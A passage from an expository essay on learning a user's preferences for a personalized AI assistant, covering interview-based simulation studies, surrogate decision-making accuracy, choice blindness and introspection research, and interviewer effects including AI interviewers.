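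The extra answers did have some value. Peng and colleagues also measured how well the simulated answers predicted who would give higher or lower answers than others. The correlation with the real answers was about 0.20 with the full data and 0.15 with demographic facts. That is a real improvement, but 0.20 is still a weak correlation for a model given over two hours' worth of a person's questionnaires.

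### Why the results differ

Sample size explains little of the disagreement. Su and colleagues' 46 participants were too few to detect a two-point improvement, but enough to rule out one as large as Park and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues had far more participants and also found little improvement in accuracy.

Overlap between the interview and the test probably explains more. Deng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' interview and survey both covered politics, values and family background, so the model may have been predicting answers closely related to ones it had already read. To reduce this overlap, Park and colleagues had already compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs), first with a language model and then by hand, and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely. This prevents the model from copying an answer, but the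 interview and survey still share many subjects. The transcripts stated or implied the answers to about half of the survey questions.

This overlap weakens any claim that a general interview lets a model predict a person's answers on unrelated subjects. But an assistant's developer can choose an interview that overlaps with what the user will ask about. For example, if Joan will need help with her mother, the interviewer should ask about her mother.

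Another explanation is that interviews reveal attitudes but not decisions. Park and colleagues' results support this, because the same transcripts that improved predictions of survey answers did not improve predictions of choices in the games. But this can't simply be a difference between words and actions, because Su and colleagues' participants only had to say what they would do in hypothetical dilemmas, and the interviews still didn't help predict their answers.

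The dilemmas and games both require people to weigh several considerations against one another. Someone can say whether she trusts the courts without weighing anything, and may have held that opinion for years. But Joan has to weigh her mother's independence against the risk of another fall, her brother's opinion and the cost of help. Knowing that Joan values independence doesn't reveal how much risk she would accept for it.

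Su and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people describe themselves in general terms and rarely state the rules they would follow in particular situations. They recommend asking about situations that resemble the decisions to be predicted, preferably ones the person has actually faced. Deng and colleagues' success with a similar advertisement is mildly encouraging. But Su and colleagues' fixed follow-up questions already covered forced compromises and broken rules. GPT-5 cited the answers in 59% of its multiple-choice predictions, but doing so did not make it more accurate. The researchers think the questions would have to resemble the dilemmas even more closely.

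The results also fit the view that people construct their preferences. If Joan forms her ranking only when she faces a dilemma, no earlier transcript could contain it, however good the interviewer was. A retest, which would require no new interviews, would help to separate this explanation from Su and colleagues'. If people repeated 80% of their answers to the 25 dilemmas two weeks later, they would have fairly stable preferences that the interview had failed to bring out. If they repeated only half, any interviewer would have much less to find.

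Both explanations can be partly true, since Joan may have a firm rule about her mother wandering at night and no settled view about what to do if her mother can still think clearly but needs lifting.

### Interviews and pairwise comparisons in equal time

None of these studies shows whether Joan should spend two hours being interviewed or two hours choosing between replies. No published study seems to have given the two methods equal time and then tested which better predicts a person's choices between new replies from an assistant. GATE came closest, but it gave people only five minutes and compared asking them questions with having them label online articles. In *PRISM-X*, people preferred models trained on choices to a model given a written description of the user, but the description didn't come from an interview, and nobody matched the time spent on each method.

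*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a robotics study, compares how tiring the two approaches are. Each participant watched videos of an assistive robot for people with paralysis, compared pairs of robot settings, and gave open-ended feedback. Full coverage would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and they found the comparisons severely tiring. The study did not test which method better predicts a choice between two pieces of advice.

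At that pace, two hours would yield about 164 comparisons, or 360 if each took 20 seconds, as Joan's choice about the grab rails might. *One Adapts to Any* used at most 150 per person, so a fair test would need a reward model trained on considerably more of Joan's choices than that.

Such a test should have people choose between new replies twice, two weeks apart, and should report the majority baseline. It should also separate familiar requests from ones in which an important circumstance has changed. The comparisons would probably better predict choices about tone and length, which people rarely mention in interviews. The interview is most likely to do better when circumstances have changed, such as when Joan's mother starts wandering at night. A third group could spend one hour on each method, which may well be the best use of the time.

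### How well relatives predict

People aren't especially good at predicting one another's choices either, even when they are close. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors often have to ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Researchers test this by giving patients hypothetical cases and asking their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives. The representatives, who included relatives and others, were right about 68% of the time. Those whom the patients had chosen themselves were no more accurate than the next of kin.

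Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. On a set of mostly easier cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%.

Predictions can be highly accurate and still be no better than guessing the most common choice for everyone. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 people predicted whether a patient they represented would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. They were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

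Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand does not reliably make relatives' predictions more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it made no difference in the studies they describe. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) later reviewed research relevant to dementia in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. They found a median accuracy of 71% and mixed results for prior discussion. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the relative. In another, of 2,750 pairs, discussion made relatives less uncertain but no less likely to be wrong. *I Wish I Knew* reaches a similarly discouraging conclusion about such conversations.

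The result most relevant to interviewing comes from a small study of 60 pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review. Relatives who listened to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team made better predictions than relatives who didn't. Perhaps this is because someone outside the family asks about things that relatives think they already know.

Relatives tend to overestimate how well they know each other's preferences. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) asked 90 pairs of relatives in Saudi Arabia to rank 47 statements about the end of life, once for themselves and once as they thought the other person would. Three-quarters said they were familiar with the other's healthcare preferences. But their predictions correlated more strongly with their own rankings (0.68) than with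 the other person's (0.42). After the researchers accounted for people's own views, the correlation with the other person's ranking fell to 0.26.

Parents and children did worst at predicting which medical outcomes the other would find acceptable, with 35% accuracy. They were mostly healthy and 35 years old on average, so the figure may not apply to a daughter who has cared for her mother for years. Joan should still bear it in mind, because her story about the window shows what she herself would hate about losing her independence, and her mother may mind other things more.

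### Letting an assistant decide

A model may not have to be very accurate to match relatives' poor record, but that alone doesn't justify letting an assistant decide on someone's behalf. As Shalowitz and colleagues note, asking relatives also respects their place in the patient's life, and patients may care who makes the decision as well as what it is. Doctors turn to relatives because the patient can't answer, whereas an assistant can usually ask Joan herself, and a question about her mother's care would take her a minute.

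Medical ethicists disagree about whether AI should make such predictions even for patients who can't answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* supports the idea because relatives often predict badly and find the responsibility very stressful, and because many decisions have no medically best option and depend on the patient's values. Those are good reasons to want an accurate predictor, but they don't show that one exists.

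Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's digital footprint shows what they wanted, people can read that evidence themselves, with more of its context than a language model trained on it would preserve. If the footprint doesn't show this, the model will give a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want.

This argument doesn't account for indirect evidence, which a model may be able to put together when a busy doctor can't. Some of Park and colleagues' predictions relied on such evidence. One participant hadn't said whether she had a supervisor at work, but the model could infer that she probably didn't because she had said she was enrolled in school. That question was about her circumstances, though. When Su and colleagues' auditor looked for indirect evidence about dilemmas, it would have done better to go with the majority.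 Marchegiani's argument therefore seems right, at least for now, about the decisions that depend most on a person's values.

Su and colleagues conclude that a simulated respondent shouldn't make such decisions for someone without checking with that person. An assistant can still use a prediction when a mistake would do little harm. If it guesses that Joan will want to hear about grab rails first and she doesn't, she can skip a paragraph. It should not use the same guess to cancel a visit to a care home that her brother has arranged. If Joan has stated a rule that seems to cover the case, the assistant could show her the passage and ask whether the rule still applies.

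The mistakes may also harm some users more than others. When GPT-5 misread relevant evidence in Su and colleagues' study, it tended to predict that people would follow the rules, keep the peace and honor every obligation. For example, it predicted that people would talk things over with the friend who kept cancelling, when they had chosen to withdraw or set a limit. A user who usually agrees with the majority would seldom notice this bias. It would most harm people with less common values, who also have the most to gain from a personalized assistant.

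## Whether people can say why they prefer what they prefer

Joan says she picked the reply about grab rails because of what happened to her grandmother. But she may have picked it because it was shorter or because it was on the right of the screen, and only thought of her grandmother when the interviewer asked for a reason. The story would still be true and would still show something about what she fears, but an assistant that relied on it to predict her next choice could easily predict wrongly.

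### Stockings and swapped photographs

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

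Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what makes someone like a thing, without observing their own minds at all. Another of their experiments supports this. Students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some of them without a passage about the mess in a baby's crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read it said that it increased the impact, and students who first read the scene without it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than guesses.

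This suggests a way to judge Joan's explanation. If strangers who knew only that a woman had picked the grab rails would guess that she values her mother's independence, then hearing it from Joan is weak evidence about her in particular. No stranger would have guessed the detail about asking permission to open a window, so it is better evidence about Joan, although it could be an accurate memory that had nothing to do with her choice.

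Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, so their experiments don't show that people are always wrong. They accept that something else may have mattered more than position to some shoppers, and that others may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. They also expect people to report an influence correctly when it is noticeable and a plausible cause. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings, but Joan may have a good reason to prefer one of her two replies, because they give quite different advice.

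*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the proper object of introspection. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because to predict Joan's choices the developer needs to know what would cause them to change.

In an experiment by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. As Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) recount in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but for three of the 15 pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed 13% of the swaps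 immediately, and 26% counting those they mentioned later. When they didn't notice, their explanations were about as certain, specific and emotional as those for their real choices. The researchers call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a detection rate of 27.5% when they repeated the experiment with 80 people.

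However, some people who say nothing have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. When they were later told about the trick and asked to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 84%, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, even if they didn't report it. Ten people never objected, but nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In three experiments described in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

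So people know their own choices better than the early studies suggested. This should only partly reassure an interviewer, because eight of the ten participants who stayed silent said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If an interviewer misreads her notes and asks Joan why she wants her mother to move in, Joan may give a fluent answer out of politeness.

### Preference labels and the reasons attached to them

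Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants pointed out 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never pointed out any. One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

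Nine of these people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so they had noticed too. Swaps may also be harder to notice in unfamiliar AI text than in most other material. Wu cites earlier research in which people caught between a third and a half of the changes to their own answers on moral and political questions. Joan would probably object if she read on a page that she wanted her mother in a care home.

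Wu concludes that the preferences used to train models are unreliable. The swaps alone can't show this, because the computer had already recorded people's real choices, and nobody swaps the responses in ordinary data collection. The experiment is a better argument against trusting written explanations, such as those in Community Alignment, because an explanation can be fluent and fit the chosen response without containing the reason for the choice.

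Test-retest agreement is a better check on the choices themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a participant rated the same reply to the same message more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference and answered because the task required it, and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like mistakes, and one looked like a genuine opinion that hadn't settled.

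Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how much of PRISM is noise. Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable. PRISM participants rated several replies to the same opening message, so the same greeting could deserve a higher score next to three bad replies than next to three good ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

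The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 will be very consistent and will also raise the average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering people this way improves a reward model. Filtering is no use for a personal assistant anyway, because the developer can't replace Joan with a more consistent user and can only try to find out which of her answers are stable.

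The strength of a preference is one clue to whether a person will repeat it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

To see what this means for a single answer, suppose that Joan has a stable preference between two replies and reports it correctly with probability p each time. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

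agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73.9% implies that p is about 0.85, and agreement of 58.6% implies that it is about 0.71, so about 15% of strong preferences and 29% of slight ones would be errors. These figures are rough because the sample was tiny and the formula ignores ties. The calculation also assumes that there is a stable preference to report, which someone who thinks Joan constructs her preferences would dispute.

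Errors in close calls seem to be especially harmful. In another experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. The reward model lost nearly all its useful signal when the reversed pairs were those whose responses had the most similar scores, but kept most of it when they were the most clear-cut pairs. The usual accuracy test may not reveal milder damage. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer should therefore record how strongly Joan prefers a reply, show her some of the same pairs again a few days later, and rely less on the judgments that change.

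### What "more helpful" means to Joan

Repeating a question won't reveal that someone understands it differently from other people, because each person may still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful," which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. A developer could mistake these three interpretations for three different preferences. To detect this, the researchers suggest cognitive interviews, among other methods.

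Cognitive interviewers usually divide answering a question into four steps, following a model that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed in 1984. A person has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and turn it into one of the permitted responses. An answer can go wrong at any of these steps.

Suppose Joan is asked to "choose the more helpful reply" from two replies about her mother's fall. One lists grab rails and fall alarms. The other acknowledges how frightening a parent's fall is and suggests asking the doctor to review her mother's medicines. Joan first has to decide what "helpful" means, and whether the reply should help her or her mother. She then recalls what she knows about the fall and what she has already done. Next she judges which reply is better, perhaps weighing a practical list against a kinder tone. Finally, she has to choose one, even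 if she would like to combine them or thinks both are useless.

The interviewer can ask Joan to think aloud, saying whatever passes through her mind as she chooses. Joan might say that the list is good, but she ordered the rails on Tuesday and hadn't thought of the medicines, so she'll take the other reply. Without this remark, a developer might wrongly conclude that she likes sympathy, or that she no longer cares about keeping her mother at home.

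The other main technique is verbal probing, in which the interviewer asks about particular steps, usually after the person has answered. "What did 'helpful' mean to you here?" is about understanding, "What did you remember about the fall as you read this?" is about recall, and "How did you decide between them?" is about judgment. "Was there an answer you wanted to give but couldn't?" checks whether the two buttons were enough. A good probe doesn't suggest its own answer. If the interviewer asks, "Did you take 'helpful' to mean practical?", Joan may simply agree.

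If interviews with a couple of dozen people show that they understand "helpful" in several ways, the developer can rewrite the instruction. "Choose the reply that would be more use to you this week" is clearer, and the developer can ask about tone separately. The developer should then test the new wording on other people, because it may cause new problems. For example, some people might wonder what to do if their problem isn't urgent.

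This helps with only part of the problem. Better wording can't give someone a preference between two greetings, although a "no preference" button would let her say she has none. Probes can also create what they are supposed to detect. Joan may have pressed the button with no particular definition of "helpful" in mind and come up with one only when the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson also think people answer questions like "How did you decide?" by guessing.

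### Thinking aloud and going back over a decision

In a 1980 article and a later book, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can reliably report the thoughts they are attending to, or have only just had. Joan should therefore say her thoughts aloud while she chooses. She should first practise on something neutral, such as a multiplication problem, and the interviewer should say little except to remind her to keep talking. If speaking would interfere with the task, she can report her thoughts immediately afterwards, provided the task was short.

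Above all, the interviewer shouldn't ask Joan to explain herself. In Ericsson and Simon's view, putting a thought into words may slow her down, but it shouldn't change what she thinks next. Explaining a thought, though, makes her look for connections she might never have considered otherwise, and those could change her choice. This also suggests why the stockings survey went so badly. The interviewer asked shoppers why they chose as they did, and the position of the stockings may never have entered their thoughts.

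For the same reason, thinking aloud can't reveal an influence that Joan isn't aware of. If she tends to pick whichever reply is on the right, she won't mention it, and the developer will only discover it by swapping the replies. Thinking aloud for 20 seconds about two replies also won't show how she makes a decision that takes weeks.

For bigger decisions, an interviewer can use the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying experienced decision-makers such as fireground commanders. The interview focuses on one difficult decision the person actually made. Suppose Joan chooses deciding last year whether her mother should stop driving. She first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then repeats it back and works out a timeline with her. A neighbour mentioned a scraped gatepost, Joan went along on a drive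 to the shops, and a week later she and her mother agreed on no more driving after dark.

The interviewer next goes through the points where Joan could have acted differently, asking what she noticed during the drive, what she was trying to achieve, whether she considered taking the keys away, and what else she needed to know. Joan might say that her mother drove well but couldn't read a road sign in the dusk. That answer is more useful to a developer than "I value independence" because it shows what risk she accepted and what evidence made her set a limit. At the end, the interviewer can ask what she would have done if her mother had got lost on the way to the shops. Her answer to that deserves less weight because it's about something that didn't happen.

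Klein found that fire commanders often didn't compare options. They recognized a familiar kind of situation and took the first action that seemed likely to work. An interviewer who asks Joan how she weighed safety against independence may therefore get a careful account of a comparison she never made. Asking whether she considered any other option is safer.

The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed the elicitation interview, which concentrates on a single moment in a person's experience. The interviewer helps the person return to that moment by recalling what she could see, hear and feel, a technique that police also use with witnesses. The interviewer then asks about the experience step by step without suggesting what it contained, using questions such as "What happened when you saw the pictures?", "What did you look at first?" and "How did you know that you had decided?" The interviewer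 never asks why, and if the person starts to justify or generalize, the interviewer brings her back to the moment. Signs that she is really remembering include speaking more slowly, using the present tense and gazing into empty space.

Petitmengin and colleagues tested this method by repeating the experiment with the swapped photographs. Thirty students, none trained in the technique, made 15 choices each, and the experimenter swapped the photograph after three of them. After two of the swaps, the students answered the usual question about their reasons. After the other, they had an elicitation interview lasting 17 to 45 minutes while the photograph lay face down. They detected 80% of the swaps with the interview (20 of 25) and 33% without it (16 of 48).

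These totals include some vague cases, in which students identified the photograph only after learning of the trick. Counting only immediate objections and clear, spontaneous identifications gives 17 of 25 against 9 of 48, still a large difference. But the interviewer had made the swaps and so knew which photographs were false. The researchers checked the recordings for hints about the faces and argue that the interviewer's knowledge couldn't have biased the result, but they also say the interviewer had to do everything possible to help people remember. An independent interviewer would have made the result more convincing.

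Another limitation is that the experiment measured whether students recognized a wrong photograph, while an assistant's developer would like to know whether they could accurately describe how they chose. The interviewer had students recall the photographs repeatedly, so they were naturally better at recognizing a wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues infer that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. But a shopper could remember exactly which stockings she chose and still not know that their position influenced her.

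*First-person access to decision-making using micro-phenomenological self-inquiry* (Sparby, Lumma and colleagues, 2021), the only replication attempt covered here, had untrained people guide themselves with a written document instead of an interviewer, and the result didn't replicate. The researchers suggest that the original study may have had a weakness, that their self-guided format may not have worked, or that people need training to question themselves in this way. At the least, a developer shouldn't expect the same benefit from handing Joan a list of questions. A language model could ask them one at a time and follow up on her answers, but if it communicated only by text, it couldn't see her look away or hear her slow down.

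### Which explanations deserve trust

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people do know something about their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices, much as a personalized reward model does, and compared them with the reported weights.

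The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Other people, who saw all of someone's choices and earned more if they guessed the weights correctly, did worse than the person who had made the choices. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour, as an observer would.

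The task was much easier than explaining a choice about one's mother. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, reported on it straight afterwards, and had the nine attributes in front of them, whereas Joan would have to work out for herself which features of a reply mattered. About half of those who chose between homes relied on a single attribute, although the correlations remained high when these participants were excluded. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had. A developer therefore can't assume that Joan's account is accurate just because she seems reflective.

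Still, the results fit Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that people can report noticeable and plausible influences. They also help explain the weak correlation in PRISM between people's general ratings and their reasons for particular choices. Morris and colleagues asked people about choices they had just made, whereas PRISM participants gave their general ratings before their conversations.

It therefore makes sense to trust Joan more about a recent choice than an old one, more about a particular occasion than her habits, and more about what happened than why. Suppose she says, a minute after choosing the grab rails, that she pictured her mother reaching for the towel rail and then stopped reading the other reply. That is probably a better guide to this choice than her statement that she believes in independence, or even her story about her grandmother. The general statement is still useful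 because it expresses a standard she wants to live up to, and she might want her assistant to remind her of it when she is tempted to choose differently.

Joan may have invented the towel rail too. Detail doesn't guarantee that an account is true, since people described the swapped photographs in as much detail as the ones they had chosen. Some students in Petitmengin and colleagues' study said they had mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper. The interview alone can't confirm this, but the researchers suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements.

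A developer can at least test whether Joan's account predicts her later choices. If she chose the grab rails because she pictured the bathroom, she should prefer advice that makes the bathroom safer over equally practical advice about the stairs. If she chose them to preserve her mother's independence, she should reject a safer bathroom that her mother could use only with a carer present. The developer can write pairs of replies that differ only in these ways and show them to her a few weeks later, without reminding her of what she said.

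Such a test needs two comparisons. Predictions from Joan's account should be more accurate than those of an observer who has seen only her earlier choices, as in Morris and colleagues' experiments. They should also be more accurate than predictions from the reason most people would give for picking the grab rails. Otherwise, her explanation may just be the common belief that Nisbett and Wilson described.

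Morris and colleagues compared people's reports only with choices they had already made, so their results don't show whether accurate reports predict later choices. The closest evidence is discouraging. Su and colleagues asked people about rules they had followed and broken, but the answers didn't help GPT-5 predict how the same people answered the dilemmas.

Even a successful test wouldn't prove that Joan had given the real reason for her original choice. She might have invented a reason and then begun to act on it. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, and others in which altered answers to political questions shifted people's voting intentions. This would be a serious flaw in the test for a psychologist studying introspection. It matters less for an assistant, which has to give advice that suits Joan now and can use a reason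 she made up in March if she still chooses by it in June.

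## How the interviewer changes the answers

The reasons Joan gives also depend on who asks. She might stress safety to a nurse who has treated many broken hips. She might say less about independence to a friend who has just moved her own father into a care home, so as not to sound critical. An interviewer can influence her answers by who they seem to be, how they word a question, which answers they follow up, and what they seem to approve of.

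The best-known experiments on the interviewer's identity concern race. In 1942, Black and white interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center questioned comparable groups of Black residents of Memphis. *Interviewing in Social Research* (Herbert Hyman and colleagues, 1954) reports that 62% of those with a white interviewer said it was more important to concentrate on beating the Axis than to make democracy work better at home, compared with 39% of those with a Black interviewer. Asked how Black people would be treated if Japan conquered the United States, 45% of those with a white interviewer said "worse," compared with 25% of those with a Black interviewer. Speaking frankly to a white stranger could be dangerous in segregated Memphis, so the answers to Black interviewers were probably closer to what people thought.

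The wording of a question can matter as much, even with the same interviewer. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% of Americans thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of a similar group thought it should forbid them. Joan might likewise be equally reluctant to "let" her mother live alone after another fall and to "stop" her.

Follow-up questions are harder to judge because each one can be fair on its own. Joan's story contains both the window and the last winter. If the interviewer asks three questions about the window and none about the winter, the transcript will be mostly about independence, and a model that reads it may assume independence matters most to her because it takes up the most text. Approval influences answers more directly. In *Verbal Reinforcement and Interviewer Bias* (1956), Donald Hildum and Roger Brown found that an interviewer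 who said "good" after certain answers got more answers of that kind, while "mm-hmm" had no such effect. Language models often praise people, so this is an obvious risk with an AI interviewer.

Brady West and Annelies Blom reviewed decades of such research in *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (2017) and found that interviewers affect nearly every stage of a survey, from finding and recruiting people to asking the questions and recording the answers. An interviewer's race or gender tends to matter most when the question is about race or gender. Experience seems to help interviewers win people's cooperation more reliably than it improves the answers. In many of the studies, interviewers weren't assigned at random. When each interviewer works in one neighborhood, researchers can't easily separate the interviewer's influence from real differences between neighborhoods.

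### The design effect

Because interviewers differ, answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble one another. Statisticians measure this with ρ (rho), the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If each interviewer questions m people, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

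If each interviewer does 50 interviews and interviewers account for 2% of the variance in answers (ρ = 0.02), the variance of the survey's average is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people by 20 interviewers is therefore about as precise as 1,000 / 1.98, or 505, interviews without interviewer effects. A 2% share has this large an effect because an interviewer's influence doesn't average out over her 50 interviews, while the differences between the people do.

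For a single person, the same 2% matters much less. It implies that the standard deviation of interviewers' influences is about 0.14 (√0.02) times that of the answers. So if a developer only wanted to know about Joan, the choice between two ordinary, well-trained interviewers would usually make little difference. The exceptions are questions like those in Memphis, where the interviewer's identity is directly relevant to the subject.

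### One interviewer for everyone

If a single AI interviewer questions all 1,000 people, nobody can estimate ρ, because there is no second interviewer to compare the AI with. The AI's influence becomes a bias that everyone's answers share instead of variation between interviewers, so the data will look less noisy than before.

That is misleading. If the AI were one interviewer drawn from a pool in which ρ is 0.02, the formula would give a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, and the 1,000 interviews would give about as much information as 48 independent ones. A million interviews would be equivalent to only about 50 (1 / ρ), since they would all share the same bias.

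If the same AI interviews Joan and Farid and pushes their answers equally far towards independence, a developer can still see that Joan values it more. But to advise them, an assistant needs to know how Joan ranks independence against safety, and how Farid ranks it against having his mother near him. Because the shared bias makes both seem to value independence more than they do, the assistant would give both of them advice that suits Joan.

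An AI interviewer can also change when its underlying model is updated. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes preparations for interviews about migration policy with 571 people in Germany. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the researchers planned to start. With the same instructions, the new model wandered off the subject and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. They noticed the change because they were testing the system at the time. A developer who let the model update automatically might wrongly conclude that users had become more talkative.

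A developer can detect a bias shared by all the interviews only by deliberately varying them. Users could be randomly assigned different voices, question wordings, topic orders or models, and the groups then compared. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that speech software can use a different voice for every call. They knew of no experiment that had chosen voices to suit the respondent, but related work suggested that this might have much the same effect as changing the human interviewer. Matching voices to users' backgrounds might put people at ease, but without random assignment it would also give each group its own bias, which a developer could easily mistake for a difference in values.

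### What people will tell an AI interviewer

According to Tirumala and colleagues, years of research suggest that people often answer sensitive questions more frankly in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in web surveys* reaches a similar conclusion about web surveys in general, but adds that the result depends on the survey and its respondents.

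The Irish Times covered the subject in *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026). A *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor on the same question, which Guillaud (2026) summarizes in *Qui pose la question ?*, relies on two main pieces of evidence, neither of which is a controlled comparison of human and AI interviewers. One is Britain's Skills and Employment Survey. In 2024, 14% of workers told a face-to-face interviewer that they were dissatisfied with their jobs, while 23% said so online. The samples were large, with just over 2,800 interviews face to face and 2,650 online, according to WISERD, a Welsh research institute. But Butt, Jessop and colleagues, who compared the two versions, note that the sampling design also differed, so politeness may not explain the whole gap. The online version also shows only how people answer without a human interviewer, not how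 they answer an AI one.

The other evidence comes from small trials by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. In the early trials, AI interviewers got short answers with little detail, and some participants asked ChatGPT for the "right" answer. Later participants could reply with voice messages. Those who distrusted AI still said little, but others found the AI less judgmental than a person, and people who could use a language other than English said far more than in face-to-face interviews. If this pattern holds, an AI interviewer would produce detailed profiles only of users who are comfortable with AI.

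Other studies suggest that a chatbot seems less judgmental. Participants in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) were comfortable sharing information with either a chatbot or a human, but preferred the chatbot for personal thoughts. Joan might find it easier to tell a machine that she dreads having her mother live with her. But this advantage may shrink as AI interviewers become more like people. Tirumala and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people disclosed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers.

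*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews and found that people who spoke used 236% more words than people who typed. Coders found only 28% more themes in the spoken answers, so most of the additional words probably elaborated on the same points. Participants said they were about equally willing to open up either way, but 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

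People mostly rate AI interviewers well. In the German study, people who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as an ordinary questionnaire on the same subject. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people who talked to its AI interviewer by phone felt at least as comfortable with it as with a human.

We can't learn much from either result about people who dislike the idea of being interviewed by an AI. Of the 70 people who answered the second round of phone calls, 29 hung up during the introduction, where they were told they were talking to an AI, and only 30 finished. In the German study, completion also varied between the voice and text versions. A human interviewer asked the phone respondents for their opinions of the AI, which may have influenced what they said. Compared with people who were given 123 questions, people who answered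 46 thought the same AI was more natural and better at understanding them.

### Agreeing with the interviewer, and staying silent

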